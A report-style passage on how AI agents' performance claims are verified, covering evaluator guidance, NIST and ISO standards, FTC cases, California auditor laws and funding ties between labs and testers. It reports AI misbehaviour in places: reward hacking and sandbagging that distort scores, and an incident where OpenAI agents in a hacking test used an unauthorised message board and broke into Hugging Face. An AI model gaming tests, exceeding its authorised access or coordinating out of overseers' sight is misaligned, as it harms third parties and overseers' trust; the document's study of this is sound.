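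### OpenAI's advice to outside evaluators

Vendors are also trying to shape these standards. In May 2026, OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which it hopes will inform national and international standards. The playbook concerns safety evaluations of advanced models, but much of it applies equally to performance claims.

OpenAI recommends that evaluators first state which of three claims they are testing: what a system can do at its best, how it compares with other systems, or how well its safeguards resist attack. The choice of harness depends on the claim. To measure a system's best performance, evaluators should use the strongest credible harness and budget. To compare systems, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one harness for all systems or a set chosen in advance.

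A report should describe the tested system, the budget, and the checks for problems that distort scores. OpenAI lists reward hacking, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Its examples show how much these details can change a result. The evaluator METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but lowered the estimate to about 6 hours when it stopped counting successes that came from reward hacking. In a British government test of hacking skills, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with gains continuing up to the highest budget.

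Some of the advice serves OpenAI's interests. It recommends running OpenAI's models at least once in Codex, the company's own harness, and suggests Codex as a possible common harness for comparing coding agents from different vendors. When CAIS tested GPT-5.4 mini, the model scored about 12 points higher in Codex than in a plain harness, so the choice of harness can affect scores substantially. A competitor's model might do worse in a harness that OpenAI developed for its own models.

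There are good arguments on OpenAI's side too. Customers use Codex, so a score without it may understate the performance they will get, and its code is open to inspection. Codex also doesn't always raise scores. Vals AI measured GPT-5.5 about six points lower in Codex than in a minimal harness. In safety tests, a stronger harness can make OpenAI look worse by revealing dangerous abilities that the company would then have to address. It seems reasonable to require Codex as one of the harnesses for a claim about OpenAI's product, but not as the only harness for comparing vendors.

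NAAIMES shares OpenAI's broader concern about weak test set-ups, warning that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what the model could do. It also recommends a safeguard missing from OpenAI's advice, which is to adjust prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report the score on another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the final score. Reserving a quarter of an 89-task benchmark would leave 22 tasks for the final score, and a score of 80% on 22 tasks has a standard error of about 8.5 percentage points. The rule therefore works much better for large benchmarks.

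Checking for cheating also has wide support. In NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI promotes shared tools for reviewing agents' transcripts, and the Princeton researchers want evaluators to publish those transcripts. OpenAI says it gives some evaluators access to a model's reasoning where they need it, but its list of details to report doesn't include publishing transcripts or stating a margin of error. OpenAI also allows exceptions for security and confidentiality. These are sometimes necessary, but a vendor could use them to withhold the evidence a sceptical buyer most wants.

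### NIST's other work on agents and testing

In the US, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), published in February, describes three areas of work: helping industry write standards, encouraging open protocols that let agents work together, and researching security and identity. The identity research concerns how an agent proves who it is and whom it acts for. NIST also plans security evaluations that would help consumers compare products. The initiative has little to do with performance claims, however, and does not include a method for checking how often an agent completes its work.

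NIST's early consultations had the same emphasis. It asked for input on agent security by 9 March and on agents' identity and authorisation by 2 April. Technology Policy Institute (2026) found that the most common position among respondents on security, including Amazon and Microsoft, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to agents instead of creating a new one. NIST published its analysis of the responses, NIST AI 800-5, in May, according to the references in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026).

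Other NIST projects relate more closely to performance. In April, NIST (2026) listed consistent measurement of AI performance and reliability among its strategic priorities. NIST researchers are developing probes that check an agent's outputs while it works and produce a machine-readable record. This record could eventually help verifiers who now have to reconstruct events from a vendor's logs.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage method for designing an assessment of a system against an organisation's own goals. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework covers agents and would suit a buyer planning a trial on its own cases. Because each organisation sets its own goals, two buyers could follow the framework and get results that are not comparable. NIST published it as a draft in August and took comments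 until 6 October.

NIST has also started a programme, AITE, in which it tests models itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that AITE keeps its test data from developers and supplies common scoring. The programme is closer to independent verification than any of the guidelines. It began in July with models that interpret images and video, for use in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and NIST plans to add other types of AI later.

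### The international and European standards

NIST intends some of its work to feed into international standards. In 2025 it outlined a "zero draft" on AI testing, an early text that a standards committee could develop. NIST designed it as a general framework to fit with the testing standards of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Vendors took part at this stage through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the forum drew on its member companies' expertise to argue that advanced general-purpose AI poses special problems for testing.

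The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI testing. In Europe, JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act.

| Document | What it governs | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify organisations against 42001 | Published in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | An overview of how to test AI systems | Published in 2025 |
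| Other parts of ISO/IEC 42119 | Topics including verification methods and red teaming (testing by simulated attack) | In development at the end of 2025 |
| prEN 18286 (JTC 21) | How a provider manages quality under the AI Act | Draft, opened for public comment in October 2025 |
| prEN 18229-2 (JTC 21) | Accuracy and robustness of AI systems | Draft at the end of 2025 |

None of the three published ISO/IEC documents sets a success rate for agents or a procedure for confirming the rate a vendor advertises. The testing overview helps an organisation plan its tests, but a vendor could follow it and still choose easy tasks. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to monitor its AI systems but lets the company set its own performance targets.

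The European draft on accuracy and robustness comes closest to covering performance claims. But JTC 21 is writing it for systems the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Ordinary coding and customer-service agents will usually fall outside that class, so the standard may never apply to the figures most buyers of agents see.

The rules for verifiers have a similar gap. ISO/IEC 42006 covers how certifiers audit a company's management of AI, which requires different skills from rerunning a benchmark or reading an agent's trajectories. An older standard, ISO/IEC 17029, suits this work better because it covers bodies that verify claims in any industry and requires them to be competent and impartial. Organisations that check companies' greenhouse-gas statements already work under rules based on it. To use it for agents, somebody would first have to write agent-specific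 rules, including what evidence a vendor must hand over and how large a discrepancy the verifier may accept.

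## When does the law require proof, and who may provide it?

In the United States, a vendor must have adequate evidence for a factual claim before advertising it, but the vendor can produce that evidence itself. In 2026, California and the White House also set terms for outside AI auditors. Those auditors will examine safety and legal compliance, and neither set of terms requires a vendor to have a published success rate checked.

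### Evidence before the advertisement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. A company can break this ban by making a false or misleading claim, or by making a claim without adequate evidence, even if the claim later turns out to be true. According to the Federal Register (2025), the FTC alleged that Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, made an accuracy claim that was false or misleading, or that it could not substantiate at the time.

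The amount of evidence the law requires depends on the claim. Under its policy on advertising substantiation, the FTC considers factors including the type of product, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field would consider reasonable. A company that cites particular evidence must have at least that evidence. A vendor that advertises "80% on this benchmark, averaged over five runs" therefore needs records of five runs that average 80%. "Our agent resolves 80% of tasks" is harder to support, because buyers could reasonably think it covers tasks like their own, which the benchmark may not include.

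The rule on evidence matters most when the exaggeration is small. Suppose a vendor advertises an 80% success rate for an agent that succeeds on 77% of tasks. An investigator would need to test the agent on about 1,400 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would be much easier to ask for the records behind the figure and find that the vendor had none, or had published the best of ten runs.

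### Workado and DoNotPay

Workado advertised its detector as 98% accurate. According to the National Law Review, independent testing found it just 53% accurate on general-purpose content, and the FTC alleged that it did no better than a coin toss. A test on 50 ordinary texts can reveal an error this large, because a tool with 98% accuracy should get about 49 right and one with 53% accuracy only 26 or 27.

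The gap came largely from the kind of text used to train the detector. Workado claimed it had developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC alleged that the model had learned almost exclusively from academic writing and did poorly on anything else. A vendor makes a similar mistake if it measures an agent on one narrow set of tasks and advertises the result as the agent's general success rate.

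The FTC approved the final order in August 2025. Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of its detection products unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim. It must also keep that evidence, notify affected customers and send the FTC compliance reports every year for four years. None of these terms requires the evidence to come from outside the company, so a sound internal test could be enough, though it is less clear what makes a test sound. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing, and expects them to require information about how the company trained and tested the model.

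DoNotPay sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer" and claimed that the service could replace the expertise of a human lawyer. According to the FTC, the company never tested whether the service performed at a human lawyer's level, and it employed no lawyers to check the quality of the service's legal work. The FTC's final order, approved in January 2025, requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from advertising that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence.

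DoNotPay's claim contained no percentage, but the FTC still treated it as factual and asked for proof. This matters for agents because vendors often compare them to employees. A vendor that advertises an agent as equal to a human support worker would presumably need evidence comparing the two, and a benchmark score alone would not provide it.

Both cases ended in settlements, so no court decided how much evidence would have been enough. Because they also involved extreme failures, they give little guidance on closer questions, such as whether a vendor may advertise a score it got with a specialised harness that customers cannot use.

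### The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies

A state case involved a figure closer to those that agent vendors publish, and it gave an outside auditor a role. In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI product summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Paxton alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate, and Pieces denied wrongdoing.

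If Pieces uses such a metric in its marketing, the settlement requires it to disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the figure. Pieces can instead hire an independent third-party auditor to measure or substantiate the product's performance, but its marketing must then be consistent with the auditor's findings.

A buyer would ideally have both the disclosure and an audit. The disclosure would let a hospital judge whether the company's definition of "severe" was sensible, but the hospital would still depend on the company's count. An auditor could check that count, though perhaps against a definition the hospital would reject.

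To be 95% confident that the true rate of severe hallucinations was below 1 in 100,000, the auditor would also have had to review about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries (3 divided by 0.00001) and find none. A vendor without a review of roughly that size, or other strong evidence, would have had little basis for the claim.

### Has anyone enforced the rule against an agent vendor?

The FTC has brought at least one case about the marketing of an AI agent. In August 2025, it sued Air AI, which sold its products to entrepreneurs and small businesses. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) thought this might be the first consumer protection case to allege deception in the marketing of agentic AI, or in claims about replacing human employees.

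The complaint accused Air AI of misrepresenting the performance of its services, but most of it concerned promises that customers would earn substantial sums and could get refunds. Air AI settled in 2026. According to the FTC, the proposed order includes an $18 million judgment, but the defendants will pay only $50,000 because they cannot pay the full amount. The order also bans them from selling business opportunities and from making misrepresentations in the sale of any product. The settlement shows that the ban on deception covers agents and business customers, but it sets no standard for how a vendor should measure or prove a success rate.

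Few of the FTC's AI cases have been about accuracy. By DLA Piper's count, the Air AI case was the twelfth since 2024 about exaggerated AI claims, and the seventh to involve business opportunities or coaching. In a later alert, DLA Piper (2026) counted only three new cases between April 2025 and February 2026. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". With so few cases, a vendor that inflates an agent's benchmark score by a few points runs little risk of FTC action.

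There are also no federal rules written for agents. Forkast reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, found in July 2026 that no federal guidance specifically addresses agentic AI. A discussion draft called the AI AGENT Act would create an agent registration system and make the FTC the main authority for agents aimed at consumers, but Congress has not passed it.

### California's rules for verifiers

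California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 on 9 September 2026. The law creates a category of AI verifier called an independent verification organisation (IVO). The state's Government Operations Agency will designate IVOs, but the state will not certify any AI system itself.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use. When the agency writes its criteria, it must consider whether an IVO has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and stays free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but its fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for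 example for material misrepresentations in its audit reports.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the application requirements, criteria and procedures. That deadline does not cover designations, so the first ones could come later, although *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) described it as the deadline for certifying the organisations. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and funding, starting no sooner than a year after its designation.

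No company has to hire an IVO, but an early version of the bill gave companies a strong reason to do so. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would have had to presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In the final law, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but does not settle it. The change is fairer to injured people, because a certified system can still be dangerous, but it also makes an audit less valuable to the developer.

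A companion law, AB 1405, is stricter about who may do the work. By 1 January 2029, the same agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the conditions:

- Auditors cannot have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, although ordinary fees are allowed.
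- They cannot evaluate their own work, including controls they designed for the client.
- An individual cannot seek a job with the client during the audit, or audit a subject for which they had material responsibility as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.
- The report must include the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access.
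- Auditors must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

Licensed accountants automatically meet the independence and reporting conditions if they follow their profession's standards and the report covers the required subjects. This gives accounting firms an advantage over research groups and startups, which will have to create their own independence and reporting procedures.

Neither law covers performance claims. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, which does not include rerunning Terminal-Bench or counting the enquiries an agent resolved. Epoch AI and ARC Prize can therefore keep publishing scores without registering, but buyers will get no official assurance that a benchmark tester is competent or impartial. An IVO could also sell performance checks, but its state designation would be weak evidence that it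 did them well, because the agency will have judged its ability to assess risk rather than performance.

The rule on limitations would still be worth copying. Under such a rule, a verifier that confirmed the hypothetical 80% would have to disclose, for example, that the vendor had withheld the model's reasoning or supplied trajectories for only some tasks. The rule against evaluating one's own work could also cause difficulties for firms such as AIUC, which helps vendors close gaps in their safeguards before it tests their agents. If vendors used AIUC-1 to demonstrate compliance with California law, AIUC's eligibility as a verifier would depend on how far it had designed the safeguards itself.

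### The White House accord

California set standards for auditors without requiring anyone to hire one, and the federal government did the reverse. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks on the most advanced models:

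1. The company has internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

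The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also describes self-policing as one of the accord's terms. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

The arrangement originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will hire an external auditor, form its internal team and publish a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due a month later, when the companies also aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee. The auditors may therefore start before the companies have finished writing the standards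 for the controls being audited. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The first layer covers capabilities in order to detect dangerous ones, and the auditor checks whether the company's monitoring works, not what the models can do. An auditor could therefore approve OpenAI's controls without looking at any of the scores in its marketing. The accord could still help buyers indirectly if the same audit firms, once they had access to a company's records, later offered to check its published scores, but it doesn't require this.

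### The auditors' objection

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who sell audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. In one of her examples, an evaluator accepts a narrow scope that excludes the major risks and issues a favourable report, which customers might take as an endorsement of the whole system. The evaluator might also have helped design the controls it was judging.

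She proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, published methods, and independent review of the assessors' quality. Reports should state what the assessor examined and what it left out. She also warns that assurance too expensive for smaller developers will leave gaps in the market.

*I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, also calls for rules for auditors under the accord. It argues that a credible audit market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

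Both firms would gain from such rules. Schellman already holds accreditations that a new competitor would need time to get. Desai also praises the joint product from the AICPA and AIUC without mentioning that Schellman audits against AIUC's standard. Strict qualifications could also exclude technical research groups, which may understand the models better than an accounting firm. Desai partly accepts this point, writing that technical and assurance experts are both necessary but neither is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

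The objection is still correct, because an accord that promises an "independent" auditor without defining the word lets each company choose its own definition. California's two laws include much of what Desai asks for, so such rules are possible.

| | What the outside verifier would examine | Must a company hire one? | Rules on the verifier's independence | Covers performance claims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
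| FTC evidence rule | Nothing specified | No | None | Yes |
| Pieces settlement | The advertised performance | No, disclosure is the alternative | The auditor must be independent | Yes, for Pieces |
| SB 813 | Risks of AI systems | No | Criteria due by January 2028 | No |
| AB 1405 | Controls needed to comply with state law | No | Detailed, from January 2029 | No |
| White House accord | Whether safety controls work | Six companies promised to | Not defined | No |

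Congress might eventually combine these elements. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, has a subtitle on independent verification. The subtitle is in the bill's part on frontier AI, which suggests that it too concerns the most advanced models rather than the accuracy of advertising.

### What would make outside assessment useful?

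A legal duty to hire a verifier can still achieve little if the law specifies the wrong task. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The centre, a digital rights non-profit, warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important risks or protect AI companies more than the public.

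A duty to audit agents' benchmark scores might fail in a similar way. Vendors could advertise resolution rates from live use instead, or drop the numbers and call their agents "human-level". The FTC's rule is harder to avoid because it applies to factual claims in any form.

In an earlier report, the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) set out conditions for useful assessment. Those who commission an assessment should define its goals, then choose a scope and a degree of independence that suit those goals. They should not make the assessment so specific that it crowds out broader questions. Assessors should disclose their methods, the assumptions that shaped their work and the version of the system they examined.

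The right way to assess the hypothetical 80% claim depends on who needs the answer. A regulator checking whether the vendor reported its score honestly needs a tester with no ties to the vendor, and a narrow rerun of the test may be enough. A retailer deciding whether to buy the agent would learn more from a trial on its own enquiries.

Even an assessment that meets these conditions depends on the quality of the test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and contribute other expertise, but that evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor intends remain very difficult to build. A law requiring independent reruns of SWE-bench Verified, for example, would have led assessors to officially confirm scores that OpenAI had already stopped reporting because the benchmark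 was contaminated and had faulty tests.

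## Who pays the verifiers, and does it change what they find?

Most of the best-known agent testers don't charge vendors, but nearly all of them need something from vendors. A tester may accept donations or free computing credits from a vendor, or need its permission to test a model before release. The vendor may also have the right to remove material from the tester's report, share an investor with the tester, or buy other services from it. The non-profit METR has acknowledged that its relationships with AI companies affected what it published. None of the well-documented cases shows that such ties changed a benchmark score, although those cases were not set up to detect a small bias.

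### Fees and commissions

OpenAI offers to pay all the outside groups that assess the safety of its models, in cash or model-usage credits. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), some groups decline, and payment never depends on the result. California's SB 813 sets the same condition for the auditors it will designate. This condition stops a vendor from paying only for favorable results, but an assessor may still hope that a lenient report will lead to another contract. Audit firms have the same incentive in SOC 2 and AIUC-1 work, because vendors choose and pay them.

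A vendor can also pay for the test itself. OpenAI funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, but Epoch did not mention this when it introduced the test in November 2024. Epoch disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark, where no earlier model had solved more than 2%. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know about OpenAI's role.

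Tamay Besiroglu, an Epoch co-founder, said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the arrangement earlier and admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to do so. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding some material from OpenAI as a check.

This was a serious conflict of interest, but Epoch's later results do not suggest that Epoch favoured OpenAI. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3 and was willing to publish a score of about 10%, even though this was below OpenAI's own figure and embarrassed its funder. The gap does not prove that OpenAI exaggerated, because the public version used less computation than the one OpenAI had tested, and Epoch had changed the set of problems.

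In early 2026, Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath's hardest tier. The model solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had access to (18%) and 10 of the 20 that it did not (50%). If OpenAI had trained on the answers, one would expect a higher score on the problems it had access to. The other 20 may be easier, so the result does not rule out a small benefit from access. On GPQA, Epoch's score for GPT-5 was lower than OpenAI's own, by about the average gap for the developers Epoch checked.

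### Donations to ARC Prize

ARC Prize accepts donations and computing credits from AI labs, individuals and foundations, and publishes a list of donors. Sponsors get no access to the hidden tasks and no say over methods or timing. Board members and staff must disclose any shares, advisory roles, or past or prospective jobs at a lab whose models ARC Prize tests, and must stay out of decisions about that lab. ARC Prize largely enforces these rules itself.

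It has disappointed large labs more than once. It published a score of 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, and it refused to test Claude Fable 5 under Anthropic's data terms.

ARC Prize's decision to add a second harness is harder to interpret. It did so after OpenAI complained about the first, and GPT-6 Astra scored much higher with the new one. OpenAI and ARC Prize's co-founder had argued the technical point in public. A sceptic could see the change as a tester with lab donors giving way to a lab. Outsiders cannot know whether donations made ARC Prize more receptive, but because it published both scores, they can choose which to use.

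### Free credits and the Hugging Face inquiry

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its funding comes from donations by foundations and individuals, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. However, it uses large amounts of free model access.

The value of that access became clear after July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free OpenAI credits. Stan adds that the investigation used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

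The credits alone probably gave OpenAI little influence. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and the $400,000 in credits is about 0.6% of that. METR depended more on help it could not have bought elsewhere. OpenAI supplied more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, made staff available for questions, and let METR query its models unusually fast. OpenAI also set the dates METR could investigate and excluded its own investigation and planned fixes from the inquiry.

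The findings were still damaging. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It also limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the report.

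OpenAI commented on the draft too, and METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. In a footnote, METR says that it needs good working relationships with companies, and that its staff worried about discouraging others from inviting outside investigators. These concerns affected how it drafted, edited and redacted the text, although it stands by its conclusions.

### What METR left out of an earlier report

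METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. METR disclosed that each company could withdraw silently until it had approved the release of its non-public information. A company that expected a bad result could therefore have left without readers knowing it had taken part.

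METR also chose not to contest some redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

This is the clearest evidence that dependence on vendors changes what a verifier reports. It is evidence that METR left something out, but it does not show that METR reached a wrong conclusion. A careful researcher might well drop a weak claim about any company. The reluctance to compare companies would do more harm in performance testing, because buyers usually want to know which agent is better.

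METR has also criticised companies whose cooperation it needs. In May, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the section, published in February, did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poor framing. In the same review, METR agreed with a later Anthropic report that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

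### Who controls publication?

Outside assessors needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, according to contract excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025. OpenAI said it reviewed their work for confidentiality and accuracy. METR (2025) describes one material edit after such a review. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to an unpublished draft, which METR had used to explain how OpenAI responded to one of METR's recommendations. METR says its conclusions did not change.

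The agreements of late 2026 give assessors more freedom. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment.

The first results appeared in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to describe the effect of the redactions, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's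 interpretation of it.

OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. One of the four, the non-profit lab Transluce, agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Another, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms.

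| Assessment | What the vendor can keep out of the report | What the assessor can still tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | What access OpenAI refused, and how the restrictions affected the conclusions |
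| Apollo at OpenAI, according to Mowshowitz | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affected the conclusions |

Apollo also cannot use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends, which lets OpenAI screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce will give its complete findings, including those the public cannot see, to people outside OpenAI's management, on a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

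In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports two objections to this kind of arrangement. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, warns that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with employees will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor, calls the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards replies that decisions about redaction will be political and commercial. That seems a fair worry when the vendor decides what is confidential.

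Vendors can also exert control by delaying publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but much less so for a benchmark score, because a vendor could advertise 80% at launch and hold back an outside measurement of 70% until most buyers had stopped paying attention.

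These agreements all concern safety, but performance testers face similar pressure when they want to publish on launch day. Artificial Analysis, for example, tested Claude Fable 5 for Anthropic before its release. A tester that loses such access can still test the model once it is on sale, but will publish later than its competitors. Artificial Analysis nonetheless disclosed how often an older model had answered in Fable 5's place, which Anthropic would presumably have preferred to leave out.

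### Investors and other business

In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, which runs the SWE-bench Pro leaderboard. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Scale responded that it remained independent and would not give Meta access to other customers' data. That reply addresses confidentiality but not whether Scale would score Meta's competitors fairly.

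The available scores show no obvious bias against those competitors. Scale scored GPT-5.4 slightly above OpenAI's figure and Claude Opus 4.6 slightly below Anthropic's. Two results are too few to rule out a small bias. A proper check would also compare Scale's scores for Meta's models with another tester's.

Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, is one of OpenAI's four new assessors. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's assessments will be mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Goodfire may still do excellent research, but its shareholders could make an enormous amount of money if OpenAI bought the company.

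Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. One of Anthropic's evaluators is the consulting firm Accenture, which announced in December 2025 that it would train about 30,000 employees on Claude and form a business group to help clients adopt it. Accenture earns more if its clients trust Claude, but a rule about dependence would not cover this conflict of interest because Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic.

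AIUC also sells insurance for the agents it certifies, which its founders say gives it a reason to be strict. One could test that argument by comparing insurance claims on certified and uncertified agents.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that payment arrangements can corrupt a measurement comes from another industry. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to commission yearly pollution audits, and they chose and paid their own auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on about 470 factories. Roughly half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things at once:

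- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a common pool, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers measured the pollution again at a random sample of the factories.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, a pattern that honest mistakes would be unlikely to produce. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was actually over the limit. The same audit firms reported more truthfully at factories under the new system than at those under the old one, so a few dishonest firms cannot explain the difference. The factories also cut their pollution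 by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

The experiment shows that the package worked as a whole, but not how much each part contributed. Random assignment, for example, might achieve little without the repeat measurements.

AIUC-1 and SOC 2 audits resemble the old system in Gujarat most closely, because the client picks the auditor and can pick another next year. The experiment applies less directly to Epoch AI or ARC Prize, which vendors do not hire to produce a certificate. Agent test results are easier to check than pollution readings, because past emissions can't be measured again, while anyone with access can rerun a public benchmark on the same version of an agent.

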